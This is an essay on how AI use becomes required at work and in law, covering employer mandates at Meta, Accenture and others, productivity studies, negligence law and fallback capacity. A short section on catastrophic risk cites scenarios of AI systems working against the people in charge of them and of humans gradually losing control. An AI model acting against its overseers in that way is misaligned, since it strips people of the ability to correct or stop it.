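# Whether AI could become required for work, driving and government decisions, and who would hold control if it did

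## What it means for AI to be required

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that carries out tasks for which people otherwise use judgement, such as drafting a letter, reading an X-ray, steering a car or deciding whether an applicant qualifies for a benefit. Discussions of its spread usually focus on adoption, such as how many firms have bought it or how many employees use it each week. These figures do not separate people who chose the software from people who had no choice. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites an estimate that 6.8 billion people do not use generative AI, the kind that writes text and makes images, so AI is not compulsory for everyone. But there are four ways it can become compulsory in a particular job, office or trade.

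A *legal mandate* is a statute, regulation or binding official order requiring a person or body to use an AI system, or forbidding them to act without it. An *employer mandate* is a workplace rule that makes AI use a condition of hiring, pay, promotion or keeping a job. The *standard of care* is the conduct a court expects of a reasonable person or professional. Falling below it is negligence, and a court could decide that reasonable conduct includes using AI. *Practical necessity* means that no rule requires AI, but a person or organisation cannot take part in an activity without it.

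In all four cases, whether AI is required depends on what happens to a person who refuses to use it. If nothing happens, AI is not required, however many colleagues use it. If something does, it matters what the person loses and who, if anyone, imposes the loss.

### One clerk, four versions

A clerk who decides housing benefit claims might prefer to read the files herself, even though her office has an AI system that reads each application and recommends granting it, refusing it or investigating further.

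Suppose a statute forbids an office to decide any claim before an AI system has assessed it. An employee who decides a claim without that assessment breaks the law, and even a sympathetic manager cannot excuse her, because the statute binds the manager too.

If an office rule replaced the statute, she would get a warning the first time she ignored the rule and lose her job the second time. The rule would apply only to that employer's workers, so an office across town with a different policy might still hire her.

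Suppose the rule is gone too. The clerk overlooks a document that the system would have flagged, and a family wrongly loses its benefit and then its home. The family sues, which we assume local law allows, and the court finds her negligent because a reasonable clerk would have run the check. Her refusal to use the system had no consequences for her until it caused harm.

In the last version, her colleagues use the system to close sixty files a week, and the office has set its staffing on that basis. She closes fifteen without it, so she cannot finish her work. No statute, rule or lawsuit forces her to use the system, and nobody objects to how she works.

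These situations differ in when she learns what is required of her. She can read a statute or an office rule on her first day, but a negligence ruling comes after the harm and can find her at fault for a choice that broke no written rule when she made it. They also differ in whom she can ask to change the requirement. A legislature can repeal a statute, an employer can drop an office rule, and a higher court can reverse a ruling, but she has nobody to ask to repeal the backlog, because nobody enacted it.

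One kind of requirement can lead to another. An office that fears negligence suits may order its staff to use AI, which is an employer mandate. If every office does the same, a clerk who refuses cannot find another employer in her trade, and using AI becomes a practical necessity as well.

### Practical necessity and radical monopoly

Practical necessity is the hardest of the four to define, since nobody gives an order. In *Tools for Conviviality*, the social critic Ivan Illich (1973) described something very close to it, which he called *radical monopoly*. A radical monopoly exists when a type of product crowds out the ways in which people met the same need without it. An ordinary monopoly, held by a company, leaves those alternatives available. Where Coca-Cola is the only soft drink on sale, a thirsty person who dislikes it can still drink water or beer.

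Illich's main example is the car. Highways cut through populated areas and take up land, the places people need to reach move further apart, and walking or cycling stops being realistic. He thought Los Angeles had practically reached that point. People without cars were excluded there even though no law excluded them, and it made no difference whether residents drove Fords or Chevrolets.

The clerk with the backlog is in the same position as the pedestrian. Even if her office changed suppliers, or a competition authority broke up its current one, she still couldn't finish her work without AI, because the workload assumes she uses some AI system. Better products may not help her either. Illich observed that when consumers win safer cars and roads, society depends more on cars, and people who would prefer to walk are worse off. Similarly, a more accurate benefits system would make it harder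 for the clerk to refuse to use it.

Law can come late in this process. Illich writes that when funeral homes opened in Mexico's major cities, they at first struggled to find clients because people still knew how to bury their dead. During the 1960s the firms gained control of new cemeteries and sold packages that included the casket, church service and embalming. He reports that legislation to make the mortician's services compulsory came only afterwards. A legal mandate may also matter less than it seems to. On Illich's account, discrimination against the unschooled does more to keep people in school than the threat of punishment under truancy laws.

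Illich was writing a polemic, and his evidence is mostly anecdotal. He also conceded that compulsory consumption is not always easy to identify. The idea also fits things few people resent, such as electricity, since refusing it would shut the clerk out of office work too. Calling AI a practical necessity in some trade therefore describes the position of a person who refuses it, and whether that position is bad needs a separate argument.

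With AI, an extra mechanism is that other people's use adds to the work. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence and research journals with fake submissions. Someone who handles these by hand falls behind even if she works as fast as before. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, predicts the same across an economy, with everyone else needing more AI to keep up once AI-managed operations set the pace.

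Illich contrasted required tools with "convivial" ones, whose existence, he wrote, imposes no obligation to use them. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) argues that specialised AI systems which help a person solve a problem can be convivial, while "agentic" systems, which make decisions on people's behalf, are not. This distinction is reasonable if the worry is lost autonomy, but it is not a very good guide to whether a tool is required, since an employer can make a modest drafting tool compulsory and a highly autonomous agent can be optional.

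### Using, relying and depending

A clerk uses an AI system whenever she runs a file through it, but whether she relies on it depends on what she does with the answer. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) defines reliance as the observable behaviour of following or using AI advice, and *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) notes that researchers commonly measure it as the rate at which people accept a model's suggestions. If the clerk runs a hundred files and follows sixty recommendations, she has used the system every time and relied on it 60% of the time. This rate doesn't show whether she relied on it well, which depends on how often she accepted correct advice and how often she rejected wrong advice.

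*Dependence* is a state in which stopping the use of AI would cause losses that its user cannot bear or cannot repair in time. De Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2026) use the word more loosely in *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors*, a survey of 119 software practitioners about large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots. They call people dependent when a tool has become part of their routine because it is useful, and they describe the condition as usually reversible. They distinguish it from *overreliance*, which is trusting a system more than its abilities justify. Most respondents described dependence in this mild sense, and many turned to the model before documentation or colleagues but still checked its output. The survey was exploratory, so its results don't show how common these behaviors are. A programmer who fits the description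 is dependent in the stricter sense only if going without the tool would cause serious loss, such as a missed deadline that sinks the company.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots in practice, comes closer to that sense in one respect, because its criteria do not count a preference for AI as dependency while a person's other resources remain available and functional. The study is about individuals and their conversations, but for an office, too, it matters what still works after somebody switches the system off.

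Requirement and dependence can therefore each exist without the other. A statute may require a clerk to run every file through the AI system while her office keeps enough trained staff to go back to paper the next day. Another office that chose to adopt the same software, and let its experienced staff go, may be unable to stop using it.

### Consulting, following and replacing

Rules about AI also differ in how much of the decision they leave to the person. Under a *duty to consult*, the clerk must obtain the system's recommendation before she decides, but she may reject it. Under a *duty to follow*, she must issue whatever decision the system recommends. Applying the refusal test twice shows which duty she is under, once for what happens if she never opens the system and once for what happens if she opens it and disagrees.

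A requirement to use AI often falls somewhere between a duty to consult its recommendation and a duty to follow it. An office may let a clerk *override* the recommendation, meaning decide differently, but ask for written reasons and a supervisor's signature each time. If agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes forty minutes, a clerk with a backlog will rarely disagree, and a duty to consult will produce much the same decisions as a duty to follow.

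A duty to use AI also differs from a ban on the human alternative. A rule that every claim must pass through an AI system keeps the clerk in her job but adds to her work, while a rule that no person may decide claims removes her, as a ban on human driving would remove the driver. The ban also puts more at risk over time because it ends the daily practice that sustains *fallback capacity*, meaning the trained people, records and procedures that allow an organisation to do a task without the AI system.

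### Formal and effective control

*Formal control* is the legal or official authority to direct, change or stop a system, such as a clerk's authority to override its decision. *Effective control* is the ability to use that authority in practice, with the intended result and without unacceptable consequences. Economists have made a similar distinction. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. They use a small model to explain why one person can have formal authority while another has real authority.

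In the model a superior has the right to choose a project and a subordinate proposes one. The superior learns what the projects are worth with probability $E$, and the subordinate does so with probability $e$. An informed superior picks the project she likes best, worth $B$ to her. An uninformed one does better to accept the informed subordinate's proposal than to guess. His favourite is worth $\alpha B$ to her on average, where $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far their interests agree. Her expected payoff is

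$$E B + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B - g(E),$$

where $g(E)$ is what it costs her to find things out. The subordinate's proposal settles the matter with probability $(1-E)e$, although he has no right to decide anything.

The model is about people, but the benefits system can take the subordinate's place. Suppose the system is always informed ($e = 1$), its recommendations are worth 95% as much to the clerk as the best choice ($\alpha = 0.95$), and she has time to study one file in ten ($E = 0.1$). Then she follows the recommendation in 90% of cases and still gets 95.5% of the value she would get by studying every file, before counting the effort she saves. She has good reason to defer, and the better the system is, the less she loses by letting it decide. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the conditions that shift real authority to subordinates, and the clerk faces both.

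A superior who learns that a subordinate's proposal is bad can overrule it without losing anything. Dependence on AI removes that option, so better information is not enough to restore effective control. For example, a minister may know that an AI benefits system is making errors and have full legal power to switch it off, but be unable to do so because the people who could process claims by hand left years ago.

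Chin and colleagues define control more broadly, as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, people can lose control without an AI system gaining any. The minister no longer gets the benefits policy she wants, even if the software isn't pursuing a different one.

### Three hard cases

The first case is an e-mail spam filter that users cannot switch off. Refusing the filter means giving up that e-mail service, or giving up e-mail entirely if every usable service has one, so it fits the definition of practical necessity. This is true even though nobody orders users to use the filter and they perform no task with it. The stakes are low, partly because users can usually retrieve a message from the junk folder. The test must also specify for whom the AI is required. The same filter may be entirely optional for the company that runs the mail service,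 and a benefits claimant may have no way to decline an assessment that the clerk is free to ignore.

An employer can require training in AI without requiring anyone to use it. If a clerk would be disciplined for skipping the course but would suffer nothing for never opening the system afterwards, she is required to take the course but not to use AI.

The hardest case to classify is a tool that is officially optional but can affect promotion. If managers consider how often staff use the tool, this is an employer mandate, because the definition covers promotion and includes unwritten rules. If managers consider only how many files staff close, and people who use the tool close more, the pressure is practical necessity, because no rule concerns AI. The two may look identical to a clerk who is passed over for promotion, since she may never find out which measure her manager used.

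### Why the question comes up among catastrophic risks

The best-known scenarios for losing control of AI involve a system that works against the people in charge of it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also describes a "passive" loss of control, in which people delegate important decisions to systems too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight, or stop checking because they trust the results. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) classifies loss of control as a malfunction, which fits the passive kind poorly because every system involved might work as its makers intended. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes people losing control through a series of small, sensible-looking decisions, each of which saves time or money. Requirements matter in such scenarios because they remove the option of refusing to use AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues,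 2025) develops the idea into a hypothesis about the economy, culture and the state, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanism behind it. Experts rate loss of control in general as anything from implausible to likely.

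## AI as a condition of employment

A company can make AI compulsory with a memo, which is quicker than passing a statute or waiting for a court to rule on negligence. Several large companies did so in 2025 and 2026, but their requirements differed. Under a rule about *use*, a worker who never opens the tool is at fault, however good her work is. Under a rule about *results*, she must meet a target but can do so any way she likes. A rule about *training* requires only that she take a course.

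### What employers have demanded

In a memo of March 20, 2025, Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the Canadian e-commerce company Shopify, told employees that he now expected all of them to use AI effectively. Teams would have to show that AI could not help them before they asked for more staff, according to BetaKit's *Shopify CEO Tobi Lütke tells employees to prove AI can’t do the job*, and performance reviews would include questions about AI use. Lütke did not prescribe a training course, and Fortune (2025) quotes him describing the learning as self-directed. EMARKETER's *Shopify sets AI use as core expectation for workers* reports that he told staff they were "welcome to try" opting out, but that he could not see it working.

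Microsoft followed in mid-2025. Julia Liuson, who headed the division responsible for the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, wrote to staff that using AI was "no longer optional" and urged managers to consider employees' use of it when assessing them. ITPro's *If you thought RTO battles were bad* compares this with the return-to-office (RTO) orders issued after the pandemic.

Google's position is less clear. A spokesperson at first denied that reviews took AI use into account, according to Entrepreneur's *Google Reportedly Told Its Staff to Use AI More*. By February 2026, Google was counting AI use in some software engineers' reviews for the first time, according to Slashdot's *Tech Firms Aren't Just Encouraging Their Workers To Use AI* (2026). People Matters, citing interviews by Business Insider, reports that two non-technical employees had heard the same about their own reviews, and that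 some staff had informal weekly quotas. A weekly quota is a direct demand to use AI, but the reports of quotas come from a handful of unnamed employees and may describe only their teams.

Managers at Amazon's cloud division could see each engineer's use of AI tools on a dashboard and considered it when deciding whom to promote, according to Slashdot.

The consultancy Accenture trained 550,000 workers in AI in 2025, then warned senior staff that they would not be promoted unless they used it (Burleigh, 2026, *Last year, Accenture trained 550,000 workers in AI*). It also put more than $865 million into a six-month programme that retrained thousands of employees and removed those who refused to adapt, according to Rogelberg (2026, *If you want to get promoted, you’ve got to do the things*). Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, dismissed engineers who did not adopt AI tools (He, Agarwal and colleagues,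 2026, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*).

Accenture's chief executive, Julie Sweet, objects to calling any of this coercion. She told a podcast in March 2026 that nobody would have said that about requiring someone to use a computer. She has a point, because employers choose their staff's tools all the time and Accenture spent three years introducing these ones. But employers usually judge the work staff do on a computer, not how much they use it, whereas several of the 2026 rules tracked AI use itself.

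### Meta and the token count

In November 2025 Meta's head of people, Janelle Gale, told employees that from 2026 their reviews would consider their "AI-driven impact", according to HR Grapevine's *‘Core priority’* (2025). This criterion combines results with AI use, so an engineer who solved a problem by hand would apparently earn less credit than a colleague who solved it with AI. eWeek's *Meta Makes AI Adoption a Formal Part of Performance Reviews* reported that the policy was in force by February 2026 and affected promotions and bonuses.

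The number of tokens an employee uses is much easier to measure than the impact of their AI use. Tokens are the small chunks of text that a model processes, and AI companies commonly charge by the token. Fortune (2026) reported that a Meta employee built a leaderboard ranking colleagues by token use, then took it down in April 2026 after its data leaked. Employees told WIRED that colleagues had prompted AI tools repeatedly, sometimes for no good reason, to raise their numbers. This practice became known as "tokenmaxxing".

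In September 2026, Meta told engineers that it would no longer judge their impact by token counts or dashboards of AI adoption. Its new guidance says that good outcomes can come from "AI or other means". A spokesperson told WIRED that this was not a reversal, because Meta had always judged people by their contributions and had never used labels such as "AI Native" in reviews. Some employees remembered it differently and welcomed the change because they no longer felt they had to use AI where it made no sense.

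Meta has withdrawn its AI mandate, but using AI may already be a practical necessity there. The Chinese journalist 龙, in *Meta宣布调整AI绩效考核标准，“刷Token”行为被明确否定*, relays that AI agents now help with 93% of Meta's code changes and that managers will look at quality, speed and the difficulty of the problems each engineer takes on. An engineer who prefers to write code by hand breaks no rule by refusing to use AI, but she has to match the speed of colleagues who nearly all use it.

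### How common these rules are

AI Resume Builder, a résumé vendor with a commercial interest in the subject, surveyed 1,295 companies in September 2025 and found that 58% required at least some of their employees to use AI, according to IT Brew's *Most companies are requiring employees to use AI*. The 58% could include companies that require it of only one team.

The 58% figure is also hard to reconcile with other surveys. In the last quarter of 2025, Gallup found that only 38% of companies had integrated AI to improve productivity, efficiency or quality, Rogelberg reports. A company can hardly require a tool it hasn't adopted, so 58% is probably too high for companies in general. Rogelberg also cites a study of 6,000 senior executives, published by the National Bureau of Economic Research in February 2026. Two-thirds of them used AI, for about an hour and a half a week, and about 90% said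 it had made no difference to employment or productivity over three years. The trade association CompTIA found that about a third of companies required AI training, according to ITPro, but some of those may not require employees to use AI in their work.

All of these surveys count companies or executives. They don't measure the share of workers who would lose pay, a promotion or their job for refusing to use AI, which is the figure that matters under the refusal test.

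### How competition can force adoption

Fear of what rivals will do may explain why so many well-known companies made AI compulsory, even if most executives saw no gain from it. In an invented example, two firms sell the same service and each earns 10 without AI. If one adopts AI alone, it wins customers and earns 14, while its rival drops to 4. If both adopt it, neither has an advantage, both pay for the tools, and each earns 8.

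| | B stays out | B adopts |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays out** | 10, 10 | 4, 14 |
| **A adopts** | 14, 4 | 8, 8 |

If firm A expects firm B to stay out, A earns 14 by adopting AI and 10 by staying out. If A expects B to adopt, it earns 8 by adopting and 4 by staying out. A earns more by adopting in both cases, and B reasons the same way, so both adopt and earn 8 each, when they could have earned 10 each by staying out. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to stay out would not help much, since each firm would gain by breaking it, and competition law might forbid the agreement. Some of the money the firms lose may reach customers as lower prices, and some will go to the company that sells the AI.

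The compulsion disappears if the tool costs enough. Let adopting cost each firm an extra $c$. A lone adopter then earns $14-c$, and two adopters earn $8-c$ each. Adopting is worth it only if

$$14-c > 10 \quad\text{and}\quad 8-c > 4,$$

and both conditions come to $c < 4$. At $c=5$ neither firm adopts and both keep their 10. At $c=3$ both still adopt and earn only 5 each, so a moderate price rise hurts the firms without freeing them.

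Small gains from AI discourage adoption just as high costs do. Suppose few customers care whether a firm uses AI, so a firm that adopts it alone earns 9 after paying for the tool, and its rival also earns 9. If both adopt, each earns 8. Each firm is then better off not adopting, whatever the other does.

In an intermediate case, a lone adopter earns only 9 but its rival still falls to 4. Each firm then does best by matching the other. Both could stay out indefinitely, or both could adopt because each has heard that the other is about to. Joshua Brown, the security chief of a software company, told IT Brew that executives emphasized AI use partly because they feared missing out and partly because they wanted their money's worth from tools they had already bought. If he is right, some mandates have more to do with executives' beliefs about their rivals, or with money already spent on licences,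 than with any measured advantage.

A firm can be compelled to adopt AI without ending up worse off. If AI enlarged the market so that two adopters earned 12 each, both firms would still have to adopt, but each would earn more than if neither had.

The example covers competition between firms, but a similar contest can take place within one. When managers rank staff by token use, an employee can move ahead of her colleagues by inflating her count. If everyone does this, the ranking stays the same and the company pays a larger bill.

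### A firm that set out to double its output

A study by He and colleagues provides the most detailed evidence of what follows a mandate. It examined a mid-sized business software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their productivity within twelve months by adopting AI. The officer measured productivity by the number of merged *pull requests* per engineer per month. A pull request is a package of code changes submitted for colleagues to check before it joins the product. The study calls this a "2×" mandate, but it set a target for results, so an engineer who doubled her output without AI would have met it.

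The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Developers began using AI in different months, so He and colleagues could compare each person's output before and after she started, and use colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months to allow for general trends. Their baseline model is

$$\log(y_{it}) = \alpha_i + \beta_1\,\text{Adopted}_{it} + \beta_2\,\text{Post}_t + \varepsilon_{it}.$$

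Here $y_{it}$ is the number of pull requests that developer $i$ wrote in month $t$, and $\alpha_i$ is her usual level. $\text{Adopted}_{it}$ equals 1 in months when she used AI, $\text{Post}_t$ equals 1 in months after the announcement, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is what the model doesn't explain.

The company reached its target in the tenth month. Average output rose from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests per active developer per month, or 2.09 times the earlier level. Not all of the increase came from AI. In the baseline model, output rose by about 42% with a developer's own adoption and by about 10% for everyone after the announcement. The 42% is an average, because a developer's output rose by about 12% when she started using the tools and kept rising as she used them more. He and colleagues' main estimate for April 2026 is 1.46 times the earlier level.

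The size of the effect is uncertain because developers were not randomly assigned to use AI. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI, give increases of about 14% and 18%, but neither is statistically significant at the 5% level. The small change after the announcement doesn't show that the announcement was useless, since many developers started using AI in the following months.

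The study includes little about people who refused. Of the 564 developers in the main analysis, 113 never used the company's two main AI tools. Some of them may have left before the announcement, and He and colleagues do not report what happened to those who stayed.

The company also had to review the extra code. It produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many developers were reviewing them. The share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to about 21%. The announcement concerned how much code engineers produced, but within months the company could hardly have checked that code without AI. This is the same kind of practical necessity that the clerk with the backlog faces, and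 here it arose from colleagues' use of AI.

The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and developers did not open unusually many bug fixes after merging AI-written code. These measures of quality are coarse and can miss slow-growing defects, as He and colleagues acknowledge. They also describe the company as close to an ideal setting, with no limits on AI spending and many new projects. In code repositories created before 2022, the gain was about 12% and not statistically significant. The results are best read as an upper bound for other firms.

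### More code and a few more releases

A firm earns money from software that people use, and a pull request, which is a proposed code change, is several steps short of that. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked those steps in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same calendar week a year earlier, to reduce the chance that the comparison group was also using AI without the researchers knowing.

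Demirer and colleagues found that coding activity, measured in saved batches of changes, rose by 40% with tools that complete lines of code. It rose by 140% in total with agents that write code alongside the developer, and by 180% with agents that work alone. The number of projects developers worked on rose by 50%, and releases of finished software rose by 30%. In four app marketplaces, they saw a broad increase in new apps but no increase in total use of new apps during their first three months.

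They explain the shrinking gains by the human work that remains at each stage, such as reviewing changes and preparing a launch. In their model, each stage combines what comes out of the stage before it with human effort, and the two are poor substitutes. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution*, a measure of how easily one input can replace the other, of 0.25. With equal weights, which are chosen here only for illustration, a stage's output would be

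$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3},$$

where $X$ is the incoming work and $H$ is human effort. Start with both at 1, so that $Y$ is 1. Raising $X$ by 180% lifts $Y$ by only 24%, and even an unlimited supply of incoming code would lift it by only 26%. To get more, the firm needs more human effort, or AI that can do the human part.

This suggests that if only one of the two firms in the example adopts, it may gain less than the increase in code implies. More apps competing for the same amount of use would also be consistent with both firms adopting and neither gaining. But Demirer and colleagues did not measure profits, and their data leave out most software that companies write for internal use or sell to other businesses. Their evidence is compatible with the prisoner's dilemma but doesn't establish that software firms are in one.

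### Rationing

By mid-2026, cost was leading some companies to limit AI use despite the mandates. 404 Media's *The Tokenpocalypse Is Here* reports that Uber told employees to use AI as much as possible, spent its whole AI budget in four months and then capped their use. Leaked messages from half a dozen companies, including Atlassian, Adobe and Amazon, describe similar limits, and in at least one case spending had tripled to more than $15 million a month, 404 Media also reported. Meta began rationing employees' AI use a couple of months after its leaderboard came down, according to WIRED. Amazon scrapped its own leaderboard, according to Tom's Hardware.

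Accenture is the most quoted example and the least certain. ITPro's *What we’re seeing right now is just rapid escalation* reported that the company told some staff to cut back on AI for basic tasks, months after making AI use a condition of promotion for senior staff. The report relies on audio from an internal meeting that 404 Media obtained. In it, an Accenture manager says that non-engineers account for much of the token use and mentions converting PDFs into slides as one wasteful habit. The remark is a complaint rather than an order to cut back. Tom's Hardware interpreted the same recording as being about spending at Accenture's clients.

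Rationing AI does not make it safe for workers to refuse it. An employer can cap AI use and still require it, so workers may have to show that they use it regularly while staying under the cap. In the two-firm example, $c$ has risen, but it differs from task to task. Turning a document into slides may not be worth the price of the tokens. At the company that He and colleagues studied, spending on the main coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine months, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold, but $856 is still a small part of the cost of employing a software engineer. Higher prices could free workers from using AI on trivial tasks while leaving programmers under much the same pressure to use it.

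### What a worker who refuses can rely on

Most of the companies above are American, and in most of the United States an employer may dismiss a worker for any reason that no law or contract forbids. Someone who simply dislikes an AI tool, or believes it makes her work worse, has little protection unless her contract limits the employer's choice of working methods.

Disability law gives some workers a stronger claim. The Americans with Disabilities Act requires employers to make reasonable adjustments for disabled employees unless doing so would cause undue hardship. A blind analyst whose screen reader does not work with the company's AI tool could ask to do the task another way. Federal law also requires employers to accommodate sincere religious beliefs. Since the Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *Groff v. DeJoy*, an employer that refuses must show that the accommodation would substantially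 burden its business. This protection could cover a religious objection to AI, but not a political or aesthetic one.

A lawsuit against Meta may test some limits on scoring employees by their AI use. On July 13, 2026, 26 people whom Meta had selected for layoff sued the company, which was cutting about 8,000 jobs. They allege that Meta scored employees partly on token use, a measure of how much they used AI, and did not suspend the score for those on protected leave, according to the law firm Carlton Fields. A worker on medical or parental leave uses no tokens, so her leave would lower her score. Fox Business' *Meta employees sue on allegations company used AI to target workers* reports that the plaintiffs rely on disability, pregnancy and family leave laws. Meta denies the allegations and says humans made all the layoff decisions, according to Euronext.

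A win for the plaintiffs may not help someone who chooses not to use AI, because the plaintiffs say they *could not* build up a usage score. A ruling in their favour could make such scores legally risky for employers without creating a right to refuse the tools. Some laws separately address whether software may decide a dismissal at all.

Professional duties protect a narrower kind of refusal. A lawyer must keep her clients' secrets, so she can refuse an order to paste a confidential file into a system that might expose it. This duty does not entitle her to refuse a secure system, or to refuse AI for work that involves no secrets.

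In Germany, employees can also act through their *works council*, which they elect to represent them within a company. The Works Constitution Act gives the council a say over technical systems that can monitor workers' behaviour or performance, and a dashboard of each person's token use is such a system. Cornelißen (2026), in *Meta streicht den Tokenzähler aus der Bewertung*, describes token counters as a delicate matter in Germany. A council could block a token counter or bargain over it, but this would not give individual employees a right to work without AI.

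The agreement that ended the Writers Guild of America's 2023 strike bars Hollywood studios from requiring writers to use AI software for their writing, although a writer may choose to use it if the studio consents. A well-organised union had to strike for months to win that clause, and it covers only explicit requirements. If writers who use AI deliver drafts in half the time and studios start to plan around that pace, a writer who exercises her right to refuse may still find it hard to get work.

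## A legal duty to use AI where it performs better

Negligence law can make AI compulsory even if no statute or employer requires it. Once a court finds one professional negligent for working without AI, others in the profession learn that they should use it too to avoid liability.

### Tugs without radios

American courts have made older technologies compulsory in this way. Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019), trace the practice at least as far back as *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs were towing coal barges along the Atlantic coast in March 1928 when the barges sank in a storm. Neither tug had a working radio, so neither captain heard the storm warnings. Coastal carriers did not customarily carry radios, and courts sometimes accepted the lack of a custom as a full defence. Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owners liable anyway. He wrote that radios were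 not expensive, that a whole trade may be too slow to adopt a useful device, and that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

After the ruling, a tug owner who went without a radio risked having to pay for anything that sank in a storm the forecast would have helped the tug avoid, even though the court had not ordered anyone to buy a radio.

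American doctors long had more protection than tug owners. Courts usually accepted the profession's customs as a defence, and they often compared a doctor only with doctors in similar places, so a country doctor did not have to match a city hospital. Both protections have weakened. By 2009 almost half the states judged doctors by what a reasonable doctor would do, regardless of what most doctors did.

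A medical device can become compulsory quickly. In 1910 a court in Washington State held that failing to take an X-ray was not in itself negligent, because witnesses described X-rays as an extreme precaution. By 1928 an Oregon court accepted that failing to X-ray an injured eye could support a negligence claim. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), Washington's supreme court went further, finding eye doctors negligent for not giving a patient under 40 a cheap glaucoma test that their profession did not require. No other court followed that decision directly.

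Courts can also settle on a technology too early. Initial studies suggested that electronic fetal monitoring, which tracks a baby's heartbeat during labour, would halve deaths during labour and cases of cerebral palsy. Later studies undermined those predictions, but Froomkin and colleagues report that the malpractice verdicts continued.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), Hand put his test for negligence into a formula. A person should take a precaution when

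$$B < PL,$$

where $B$ is the burden of taking it, $P$ is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and $L$ is the size of the loss.

In a hypothetical example, a hospital can run an AI check on every scan for £5 a patient. The check cuts missed cancers by 0.1 percentage points, and each missed cancer costs £200,000, so the benefit is £200 a patient. It also adds 2 percentage points of false alarms at £5,000 each, which costs £100 a patient. The cost of false alarms counts as part of the burden, so $B$ is £105 and $PL$ is £200. Because $B$ is less than $PL$, a hospital that skips the check is negligent on these figures.

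The check works less well for some patients. In one subgroup it cuts missed cancers by only 0.02 points, which is worth £40.

| Per patient | Average of all patients | Subgroup |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer missed cancers | £200 | £40 |
| Software | −£5 | −£5 |
| More false alarms | −£100 | −£100 |
| **Net effect** | **+£95** | **−£65** |

The duty holds on average but not for the subgroup. If the subgroup makes up a tenth of patients, checking 1,000 people gains £95,000, while checking only the other 900 gains £101,500, so by the formula the subgroup should be exempt. But the hospital can exempt these patients only if somebody has measured how the software performs on them, because an average accuracy figure wouldn't reveal the problem.

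Whether the duty exists also depends on the doctor. A radiologist who already misses very few cancers might gain only 0.04 points from the check, worth £80, and would have no duty to use it. The price put on each harm also matters a lot. If a false alarm costs £10,000 instead of £5,000, because it often leads to surgery, $B$ rises to £205 and the duty disappears for the average patient too.

English courts balance risks against precautions without using this formula, as Berz (2026) points out in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*. She treats the formula as a way to make the courts' reasoning explicit.

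### How the duty could wear down expertise

Froomkin and colleagues expect that a duty to use better diagnostic software would save lives at first, but they worry about its later effects. They assume that machine learning, in which software finds patterns in large sets of past cases, becomes demonstrably better than doctors at diagnosis in some specialty such as radiology.

Courts would then treat the software as the standard of care. Hospitals and insurers would insist on it, since without it they could be sued whenever a diagnosis went wrong. This could happen faster than with earlier devices, because a clinic only needs to send its scans to a computer elsewhere. A duty to consult the software would also come close to a duty to follow it, because a doctor who overruled it would take a serious legal risk if the patient's lawyer could point to the software's better record.

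Demand for specialists would fall next. At first a hospital would pay for both the software and the doctors who check it. To save money, it would then employ fewer doctors and give each more scans to review, until they had time to do little more than check that the results were plausible. Medical students would see this and choose other specialties.

With fewer specialists, hospitals would find it harder to check or retrain the software. Suppose a new scanner takes sharper images. A radiologist could probably recognise a familiar tumour in them immediately, but the software would need a large new set of images labelled by experts. If the experts had retired without successors, nobody could supply the labels. The old software could label the new images only if many patients had both the old scan and the new one, and with CT the second scan would expose them to extra radiation.

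Diagnosis might then get worse or stop improving without anyone noticing, because a missed tumour can take years to become apparent. The danger grows if software also chooses the treatment. If it always recommends the same drug for a cancer, doctors collect no new evidence on whether radiation would work better. Froomkin and colleagues argue that nobody could be confident that the software would stay good, though they do not claim that this loop must make it worse.

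The fall in the number of specialists is the least certain step. Froomkin and colleagues quote the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton saying that medical schools should stop training radiologists now, a view they consider extreme. They also cite figures showing that in 2017–2018 diagnostic radiology attracted its highest share of American residency applicants since 2010. Researchers have since measured some loss of skill among clinicians who use AI, but this argument depends on the clinicians themselves disappearing. Hospitals would also have a financial reason to replace specialists whatever the courts did, so malpractice law would not be the only cause.

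Their remedy is to define the standard of care as the software plus meaningful review by a doctor. A hospital that dropped either the doctor or the software would then be negligent. They considered protecting doctors who overrule the software from liability for anything short of gross negligence, but thought this might encourage them to overrule it too often.

The remedy is expensive, because hospitals would pay for the software without saving on doctors, and some patients might not be able to afford the resulting care. Courts would also have to decide what counts as "meaningful" review. The remedy is partly meant to supply new training data, but it may produce little. If software gets 2% of cases wrong and reviewers correct a quarter of its mistakes, 1,000 cases yield five useful corrections. If the error rate falls to 0.4%, they yield one. Doctors would still take part in decisions, but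 they would have no right to work without AI.

### Why better averages may not be enough

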